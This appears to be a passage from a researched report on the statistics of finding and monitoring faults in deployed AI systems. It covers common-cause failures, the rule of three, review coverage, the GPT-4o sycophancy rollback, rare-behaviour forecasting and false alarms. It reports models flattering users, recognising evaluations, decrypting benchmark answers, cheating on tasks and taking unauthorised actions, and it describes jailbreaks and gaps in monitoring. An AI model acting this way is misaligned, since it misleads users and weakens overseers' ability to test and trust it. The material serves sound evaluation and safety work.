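The outcome also depends on delay. Börner and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the service removes people the moment they become infected, as long as it has capacity. If capacity grew with the population, however slowly, a single case could not start a large outbreak, no matter how high the reproduction number was. The service only had to keep up with new infections, and there were very few because nobody had time to pass the disease on.

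Health workers have to isolate infected people one at a time, so their work grows with the epidemic. But a company that finds a fault in one copy of an AI system may be able to repair every copy with a single update.

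## What changes when copies of an AI system fail together?

Reliability engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several components fail together for one reason. They mostly regard it as a danger. It is a danger in AI systems too, but it also makes faults much easier to discover.

### From pumps to copies

Suppose a power plant has three cooling pumps and needs only one of them to work. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a design flaw, that stops all three at once. This happens once in 1,000 attempts, so the plant loses its cooling about 1,000 times as often, although each pump is as reliable as before.

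In a handbook for risk analysts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this calculation the *beta factor model*. In this model, a share β of each component's failures (0.1 in the example) affects the whole group at once, and the other failures are independent. The NRC's models of power plants use the more detailed *alpha factor model*, in which a shared cause can also disable only some of the components.

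Analysts judge which components might fail together by checking whether they share a design or manufacturer, maintenance, and working conditions. Components that differ in one of these can still fail together. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, packing (the material that seals a pump's shaft) failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps.

Copies of an AI model run on the same weights, and their developer usually updates them together, but their working conditions differ more. A fault in the weights is present in every copy, while a fault in one firm's instructions affects only that firm's copies, and a fault in how copies handle one database affects only those that use it.

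Suppose a company runs a million copies, each with a 1% chance of being faulty. If the chances are independent, about 10,000 copies will be faulty, with a standard deviation of about 100 (the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). If the cause is fully shared, there is a 99% chance that no copy is faulty and a 1% chance that all million are. The average is 10,000 in both cases, but with a fully shared cause the actual number is never close to that. Even if a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each copy's chance of being faulty (β = 0.1), about one release in 1,000 will have a million faulty copies, and the rest will have about 9,000.

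If faults are independent, a reviewer who finds one faulty copy learns nothing about the others, and the company would have to examine all million copies to find the 10,000 faulty ones. A reviewer can find a shared fault by examining any copy.

A faulty copy can still behave well most of the time. The customer-service assistant's refund fault, for example, was in every copy but misled only one customer in 10,000. Chance affects both whether the system as a whole has a fault and whether a given conversation triggers it. Customers' questions are largely unrelated to one another, so each conversation a reviewer reads is a new chance to see the fault.

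A shared fault is in every copy from the moment of release so, unlike an epidemic, it has no early phase with few cases. If use and the fault rate stay the same, the assistant misleads about 100 customers a day, however long ago it was released. Each week of delay therefore adds about 700 misled customers, whereas in an uncontrolled epidemic each week of delay adds more cases than the one before.

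### How many checks it takes to discover a fault

Let q be the fault rate, and suppose that reviewers check interactions at random. Each check has a probability 1 − q of showing no harm, so the probability that n checks all show none is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful interaction, this has to fall to 0.05:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q.

The last step uses the approximations ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, when q is small, ln(1 − q) ≈ −q.

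Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Doctors often use it in the other direction. If none of n patients has had a certain complication, they can be 95% confident that its rate is at most 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported perfect safety records for keyhole surgery. They looked at published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

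Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI systems in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Finding a fault with 95% probability takes 299 checks if it causes harm once in 100 interactions, and 2,995 if it causes harm once in 1,000. The refund fault, at one in 10,000, would take about 30,000 checks, or three days for a team that checks 10,000 conversations a day.

The formula doesn't include the number of copies or interactions. The team needs three days whether the assistant handles a million or a billion conversations a day. Random testing to measure the growth of an epidemic has the same property, as in the Swiss proposal for 15,000 tests a day.

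The same checks can also reveal many faults at once. If a system has ten separate faults, each with the same rate q, reviewers need about 5.3/q checks for a 95% chance of seeing all ten, which is less than twice as many as they need for one.

A single example can be enough to discover a failure, partly because copies are so alike. A reviewer who finds a suspicious answer can put the same question to other copies and see whether the mistake recurs. Kaur points out that a reproduced failure establishes that a system is capable of a certain harm, while a run of harmless results is hardly evidence that it isn't, since a system capable of the harm would also produce them if the harm were rare. But one example provides little information about q, and a company may need many more checks to find out how urgent the repair is.

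### How much harm comes first

Discovery may take few checks and still come late. If the company makes C checks a day, it takes 3/(qC) days to make 3/q of them. With N interactions a day, the fault meanwhile causes qN harmful interactions a day. The total by then is

qN × 3/(qC) = 3N/C.

The number of harmful interactions a fault causes before reviewers find it doesn't depend on how rare the fault is, because a rarer fault takes longer to find but does harm more slowly by the same factor. If the company checks one interaction in 1,000, a reviewer will first see a harmful one after about 1,000 have occurred, on average. After about 3,000, there is a 95% chance that a reviewer has seen one.

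A more direct argument gives the same result. Reviewers check each harmful interaction with probability C/N. The number that go unchecked before reviewers find the first one depends only on this probability, so the rule of three applies again, with C/N in place of q. This argument also holds when the fault's rate changes from week to week.

C/N is coverage, so everything depends on whether a company keeps its capacity fixed or its coverage constant as use grows. For a fault with a rate of one in 10,000, the two policies compare as follows:

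| Interactions per day | 10,000 checks a day: time to discovery | Harm first | 1% coverage: time to discovery | Harm first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 days | 300 | 3 days | 300 |
| 10 million | 3 days | 3,000 | 7 hours | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 days | 30,000 | 43 minutes | 300 |

If monitoring capacity stays fixed, a fault takes equally long to discover at any scale, but the harm it causes grows in proportion to use. Keeping coverage constant holds the harm from each fault below the same limit, but raises the number of checks from 10,000 a day to a million.

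Whether fixed review capacity is good enough depends on whether one measures the risk to each user or the total number of victims. For about three days, each conversation has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, whatever the size of the deployment. Somebody who cares about the risk to each user could therefore reasonably leave the review team as it is. But a regulator who counts victims would see a hundred times as many in the largest deployment as in the smallest.

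The limit of 3N/C applies to each fault separately and does not reflect how serious each harm is. Giving 300 customers wrong information about refunds is a nuisance, but sending 300 payments to the wrong accounts might ruin a firm. The limit also covers only the harm done before somebody discovers the fault, which continues to do harm until somebody repairs it.

Growth can also add faults, because new users put the system to new uses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. A tendency to agree with the user matters much more when the question is about a marriage or a medical decision than when it is about a spreadsheet. If the number of faults rises with use, total harm rises too, even if coverage stays constant.

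### When random checks are not enough

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful interaction they check. If they recognise only a share s of them, discovery takes 3/(sq) checks, and the number of harmful interactions before discovery rises to 3N/(sC). At 1% coverage, reviewers who recognise one in ten allow up to 3,000 harmful interactions instead of 300. If s is zero, as it was for anyone who looked only at the final answer about the fruit flies, no number of checks will reveal the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing any conclusion from a report of zero harm.

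Software that reviews conversations can have a low s. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven AI models judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. The smallest model accepted 79% of the wrong answers, though most of the larger models made far fewer errors. A company that relied on a reviewer as poor as the smallest model would need almost five times as many checks as the rule of three gives.

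#### Faults in rare languages, tools and tasks

Some faults appear only in a small part of a system's use. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is in a certain language, and that the assistant gives harmful advice in 1% of these, so that q is one in a million overall. With a million conversations and 10,000 random checks a day, discovery can take 300 days. The total harm is still at most about 300 interactions, as the formula implies, but all of them affect speakers of the same language.

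The company can do much better if it samples each language separately. The affected language has only 100 conversations a day. Reviewers who read all of them would probably find the fault within three days, using 1% of their capacity.

Someone using this method has to guess which divisions matter. A fault may depend on a combination, such as one language with one tool and one kind of task. With 50 languages, 20 tools and 100 kinds of task, there are 100,000 combinations, and checking each 300 times would take 30 million checks. So the number of checks needed can grow with the variety of use, even if it doesn't have to grow with the amount.

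The rule of three also depends on sampling from real use. Kaur shows that finding no harm on prompts from another source sets no upper limit on harm in deployment, unless there is reason to think the two kinds of prompt are alike. Harmful cases might make up almost none of the test prompts but a large part of what users ask.

#### Samples that come in clusters

Reviewers may find it convenient to read many conversations from one customer, or many answers to one question. Observations from the same group tend to be alike, so each additional one adds less information. Statisticians measure the resemblance with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ. It is 0 if two members of a group are no more alike than any other pair, and 1 if they are identical. The *effective sample size* of n observations from one group is

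n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand conversations from one customer give about as precise an estimate as ten from unrelated customers, and so do a million.

Zhang and Martinez measured an especially strong case of this by asking each AI judge for ten verdicts on the same answer. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Asking the same AI reviewer again about the same conversation is therefore a poor substitute for checking another conversation.

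When a sample consists of groups of equal size m, the equivalent number of independent observations is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within groups. Statisticians call this divisor the *design effect*. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were worth about 407 independent ones.

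Clustering isn't inevitable. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that it made practically no difference to the precision of results based on data from Arena, a website where people compare answers from AI models. Users there rarely enter the same prompt twice.

How reviewers draw a sample can matter more than its size when they are trying to discover a fault. Suppose thousands of firms use the assistant, and a fault appears at only one firm in 1,000, where it spoils one conversation in ten, so q is one in 10,000 overall. If reviewers spread 10,000 checks at random over all conversations, they have a 63% chance of seeing the fault. If they instead use the 10,000 checks to read 100 conversations from each of 100 firms, the chance is below 10%, because they will probably have picked no affected firm.

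A company usually wants to know whether its own AI system has a fault. For that purpose, the model's weights are fixed and the conversations vary, so checks on unrelated conversations are close to independent. A reviewer who wants to know how AI systems in general behave has looked at only one system, however many copies were checked. For that question, the copies form a single cluster because they have the same weights, and 10,000 checks are worth hardly more than one.

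### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread user reports that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

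OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. An outbreak that started with 100 infections and grew by 35% a day would need more than seven weeks to reach that many people.

Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday, 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day. Staff had taken about three days to discover the problem, and the whole episode lasted about five.

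Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

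A larger sample would probably not have changed that decision. OpenAI's accounts don't give a fault rate, but users noticed the problem within days, so it can't have been very rare, and the test users had probably already encountered it. The difficulty was recognising it. Counting approving reactions is a bad way to detect flattery, because many people like being flattered. With this measure, more test users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

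The same confusion may have helped cause the fault. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company thought the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. But OpenAI had no check that applied this section to new versions. It said afterwards that it was adding one, and that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

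### Users as detectors

OpenAI thanked the users who had spoken up about the update and wrote that real-world use helps it find subtle problems that evaluations miss. In an epidemic, people with symptoms also come forward on their own.

This kind of detection grows automatically with deployment. Suppose a share u of the people harmed by a fault notice and report it. By the same reasoning as before, there is a 95% chance of at least one report by the time the fault has harmed about 3/u people. If one in 1,000 reports it, that is 3,000 people, the same number as when a company checks one interaction in 1,000. That number doesn't depend on the size of the deployment, but reports arrive sooner in a larger one. With a fault rate of one in 10,000, the first report may take up to 30 days at a million interactions a day, but should arrive within about seven hours at 100 million.

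The weakness is that u can be close to zero. Some infected people never have symptoms, and nearly all the victims of some AI faults may be unaware of them. A customer wrongly told that the refund deadline has passed may keep the goods. Sycophancy is a mixed case, since the people it misled most had the least reason to complain, and OpenAI depended on complaints from others who found the flattery irritating or alarming.

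A company may also hesitate to act on one complaint, because some complaints are mistaken. If it waits for five reports of the same problem, about three times as many people are harmed before it acts. As use grows, the company has to sort more complaints of every kind, so user reports reduce the need for reviewers but don't eliminate it.

Reports are better for learning that a fault exists than for measuring its rate. Drug regulators have long had this problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the number of such reports to classify a side effect as common or rare. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests that analysts repeat their calculations with up to ten times the number of observed cases, to allow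 for unreported ones. Once a complaint reveals a fault, an AI company can estimate its rate more easily by checking a random sample of conversations for that fault alone.

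## Does a larger deployment need more testing before release?

Reviewers and users discover a fault only after it has started to do harm. Tests before release can prevent that harm, but the number of tests a company needs may depend on how much use it expects.

### A limit on total harm

Suppose testers try m interactions, chosen at random from the kinds that users will have, and see no harm. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is at most 3/m. If the company expects n interactions after release, the expected number of harmful ones is then at most 3n/m. To keep this number below a limit B, the company needs

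m ≥ 3n/B.

With a limit of 10 harmful interactions, a billion planned interactions require 300 million tests, and two billion require 600 million. The number of checks needed to discover a given fault doesn't depend on n, but here testers have to rule out every fault more common than B/n, which shrinks as planned use grows.

The number of tests depends on B as much as on n. If B is 10, the company needs three tests for every ten interactions it plans, and if B is one, it needs three tests for every interaction. But if the limit is a rate, such as one harm per 100 million interactions, B rises in proportion to n and 300 million tests are enough for a deployment of any size. A larger deployment therefore needs more of these tests only if the company or its regulator wants to limit the total number of victims, not just the risk to each user.

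The formula gives the minimum number of tests, because it assumes that no test fails. A system whose fault rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing all 300 million tests. To have an even chance, its fault rate has to be about four times lower. If testers see one failure, they need about 474 million tests in total to support the same conclusion.

A company whose assistant handles a billion interactions a day could run 300 million tests with about seven hours' worth of its usual computing. But people or software would also have to recognise any harm in the results.

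### Self-driving cars and flight software

The same problem arose earlier with self-driving cars. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. When the report came out, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

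Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would require the cars to be involved in about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test for injuries.

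The 275 million miles don't depend on how many cars the manufacturer plans to sell, because the limit, the human death rate, is set per mile. The formula 3n/B gives the same figure. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year (n), and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013 (B), so 3n/B is about 275 million. A regulator who would accept only 100 deaths a year from the same amount of driving would have to require 90 billion test miles.

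Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, wrote that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concluded that "widespread deployment will be the true test". But other people on the road bear the risk of such a test. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, about three people would die in those six weeks.

A reply, *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, objects that commentators have exaggerated this result. Kalra and Paddock argue only that road tests are not enough, which leaves open other ways of testing a self-driving car. The reply also notes that a car ten times as safe as a human driver could be shown to be safe much sooner. Such a car has a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, compared with 5% for a car that only matches human drivers.

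Standards for flight software are far stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

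These figures are for a system that handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 per mission. Butler and Finelli also considered slower systems. If the system handles one input an hour and testers can still try ten a second, testing one copy takes about 32 years instead of 1.14 million. A mission involves only ten inputs, so the system can have a much higher chance of failure on each one and still meet the same target. The number of inputs per mission has the same effect as n in the formula.

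Some engineers hoped to avoid such long tests with *reliability growth models*, which predict a program's future reliability from the effect of earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a real experiment. After programmers had removed one bug from a program, it failed on 98% of inputs, and after they had removed six, on 0.08%. Extending this trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the program would meet the flight standard after 23 repairs. But programmers have to find each bug before they can repair it, and the 23rd would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

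### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can learn some things from a language model that they can't learn from an ordinary program. An ordinary program usually handles a given input the same way every time, whether correctly or not. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a certain behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A query with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful behaviour will almost always look harmless in a test, but testers can measure that probability and so detect the near miss.

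Their method uses these near misses to predict what will happen in a much larger deployment:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. With 1,000 queries, the highest marks the top 0.1% and the tenth-highest the top 1%.
4. Plot each of the ten scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
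5. Extend the line to the top 1/n of queries, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

Suppose that, of 1,000 test queries, the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. These are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold rise in the number of queries divides the exponent by 1.5. A straight line in the scores means that every further tenfold rise does the same. (For simplicity, this example draws the line through two points instead of ten.)

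| Number of queries | Probability for the most dangerous one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Testers who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no harm. But the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces harm in about one of every 15 attempts.

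The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on this scale. They give reasons to expect this pattern in language models but don't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

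#### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They gave the queries to four versions of Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers work. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then measured the true value.

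For comparison they used a *log-normal* forecast, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and so depends mostly on ordinary queries rather than the most dangerous ones. They also made two other kinds of forecast. The errors below are typical factors, converted from the average errors they report on a logarithmic scale.

| What they forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, log-normal |
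|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the queries | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries with a probability above a threshold | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 330-fold |

Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all settings. But the typical error was 50-fold, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, and the average difference between forecast and truth was below two percentage points.

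The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The log-normal forecast was too low 72% of the time and the tail method 34%, so the tail method errs more on the side of caution.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

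#### What the method costs

The method saves so much work partly because of how Jones and colleagues measured the probabilities. In most of the experiments, they looked for one particular harmful sentence, whose probability testers can read from the model in a single step. Real harm can take many forms. For instance, an agent might delete the wrong file after fifty steps, and nobody can list every sequence of steps that leads there. Testers then have to run the same query repeatedly and count the failures. By the rule of three, they need about 3 million runs to see a one-in-a-million event.

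Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with 10,000 queries per topic and up to 500 answers per query. The forecasts were good, typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but they covered harms common enough to show up in a few hundred answers.

They also did not test the method at the scale of a real deployment. Their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion interactions means extrapolating a millionfold. They expect the line to stay accurate over that range. They also suggest updating the forecast with real queries during deployment, which would reduce the extrapolation needed.

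### Real users and attackers

A forecast from test queries is useful only if users send similar queries after release. Jones and colleagues guaranteed this by drawing the test and deployment queries from the same pool. A company can approximate this by sampling past conversations or running a small trial, but neither will include new tasks that users think of later.

The simulated attackers also didn't learn from failure. Real attackers change their approach when a query fails, and once they find a query that works, they can reuse it and share it. So the chance that a random attempt succeeds is a poor guide to how often real attackers will succeed.

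Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, search for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested.

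### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This is now doubtful because many models can recognise that they are being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which test of web research it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

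A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else, so testers need to know whether the suspicion changes its behavior. Anthropic looked for this effect in the model's internal activity during automated audits. In Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, according to figures quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, which anyone would need to know to correct the test results.

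A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison covers a single task, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

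OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. The results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

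Tests can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and the size of the error differs between models. Even experts who have studied the same behaviour can disagree about its cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of an AISI hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

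More tests don't solve this problem. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, suspects 96% of tests, and never suspects one in real use. Then only 4% of the tests are informative, or 12 million out of 300 million. If the model suspects every test, none are informative. The tail method fails for the same reason, because it extrapolates from behaviour measured in tests. In peralice's experiment, a million more runs with the extra line would only have given a more precise estimate of the 7%.

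More realistic tests can help. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes an artificial workplace in which Claude models acted as research assistants at an AI company. When the researchers ran ordinary tasks from their own work there, the models couldn't reliably distinguish those tasks from real use. But when asked, they could pick out the alignment tests. Everyday work rarely includes an opportunity to sabotage safety research, so models can recognize a test from its task even when the setting is realistic.

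Real use doesn't have this problem, which is one argument for releasing a system in stages. If nobody has seen any harm in the first M interactions, then by the formula, the system can handle another BM/3 before the expected harm could exceed B. If B is 10 for each stage, each stage can be about 3.3 times as large as everything before it. A company that starts with 1,000 interactions could pass a billion after ten stages. But this works only if somebody would notice every harmful interaction, so the company's checking would have to grow as fast as its deployment.

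### What red-team effort should follow

A red team tries to find faults, not to prove that they are rare, so the 3n/B rule doesn't determine how large it should be. If a company gains a million users who do the same things as its existing users, its copies have the same faults as before. But more use brings out rarer queries. In the example above, the most dangerous query goes from 1 in 60 to 1 in 15 when use rises from 100,000 queries to a million. This is a reason for the red team to search harder, though not necessarily ten times as hard.

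Forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend a fixed budget. Jones and colleagues used theirs to choose between a cheap AI model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones. Following the forecast led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the two options differed more than a hundredfold, the figure for the forecast rose to 79%.

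New uses are a stronger reason to expand red-teaming than greater scale, because they can expose faults that earlier tests could not have reached. For example, a company whose assistant has only explained refunds needs to run new tests before letting it issue them.

Severity of harm matters most, because it determines how many failures are acceptable. A company that can tolerate 1,000 wrong answers in a billion interactions needs 3 million tests without a failure. If a single failure could kill many people, no feasible number of random tests is enough, and the company has to search deliberately for failures and limit what the system can do.

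Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 takes this approach to weapons, with thresholds that depend on what the model could help someone do, not on how many people use it. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower threshold, which is meaningfully helping a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company therefore released the model in two versions, with stricter safeguards in the one for general use than in the one for vetted users.

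Red teams need more time to test stronger safeguards. If universal jailbreaks take hours to find instead of minutes, a team that works the same hours as before will find fewer, and finding none will be weaker evidence that none exist.

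## When must every action be checked?

Random checks and user complaints are enough if a company can tolerate some harm before it repairs a fault. But a later repair can't undo some harms. If an agent pays an invoice into a thief's account, the money may be gone for good. Nobody can take back instructions for making a nerve agent, and a password stops being secret the first time it leaks. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) mention a leak of this kind in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, which is quick for discovery but too late to prevent the exposure.

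According to Partnership on AI, the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes of an action, whether it is reversible, and what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow, because its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cause other failures.

A company can't rely on sampling to intercept harmful actions. If it checks 1% of its agents' actions, it stops at most 1% of the harmful ones. Although copies of an agent share their faults, a company that knows about a fault still can't tell which of tomorrow's payments will go wrong. It has to check them all until somebody repairs the fault, so the number of checks grows in proportion to N. For the gravest harms, it has to check every action even if it knows of no fault, because even one such harm would be unacceptable.

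The checks also have to happen before an action causes harm. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet, but did not find an incident from January until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### Why full coverage isn't enough

Suppose agents take 100 million actions a day, one in a million is harmful, and monitors check them all. If the monitors catch a share d of the harmful actions, the number they miss each day is

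qN(1 − d).

With d at 95%, the monitors stop 95 harmful actions a day and miss 5. At ten times the volume, the same monitors do ten times as many checks and miss 50 a day.

| Actions per day | Harmful | Missed at 95% | Catch rate needed to miss only 5 | False alarms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100 | 5 | 95% | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 50 | 99.5% | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 500 | 99.95% | 10 million |

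So checking has to grow as fast as use just to keep the risk per action constant, at one in 20 million. To keep the total harm constant, the share of harmful actions that monitors miss also has to shrink as fast as use grows. A developer could get the same result by making harmful actions rarer, which lowers q. In an epidemic, by contrast, a constant detection probability can be enough.

### The flood of false alarms

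Monitors also flag harmless actions. If they flag 0.1% of these, 100 million actions a day produce about 100,000 false alarms and 95 real ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. At ten times the volume, there are about a million false alarms, and the proportion of real ones is the same.

A rate of 0.1% is realistic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of its internal AI use each week, or one to two in every thousand. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people then read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000.

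Catching more of the real cases hardly raises the proportion of alarms that are real, as Axelsson showed in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, with the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if it wrongly flags one harmless entry in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson expected operators to soon learn to ignore such a system.

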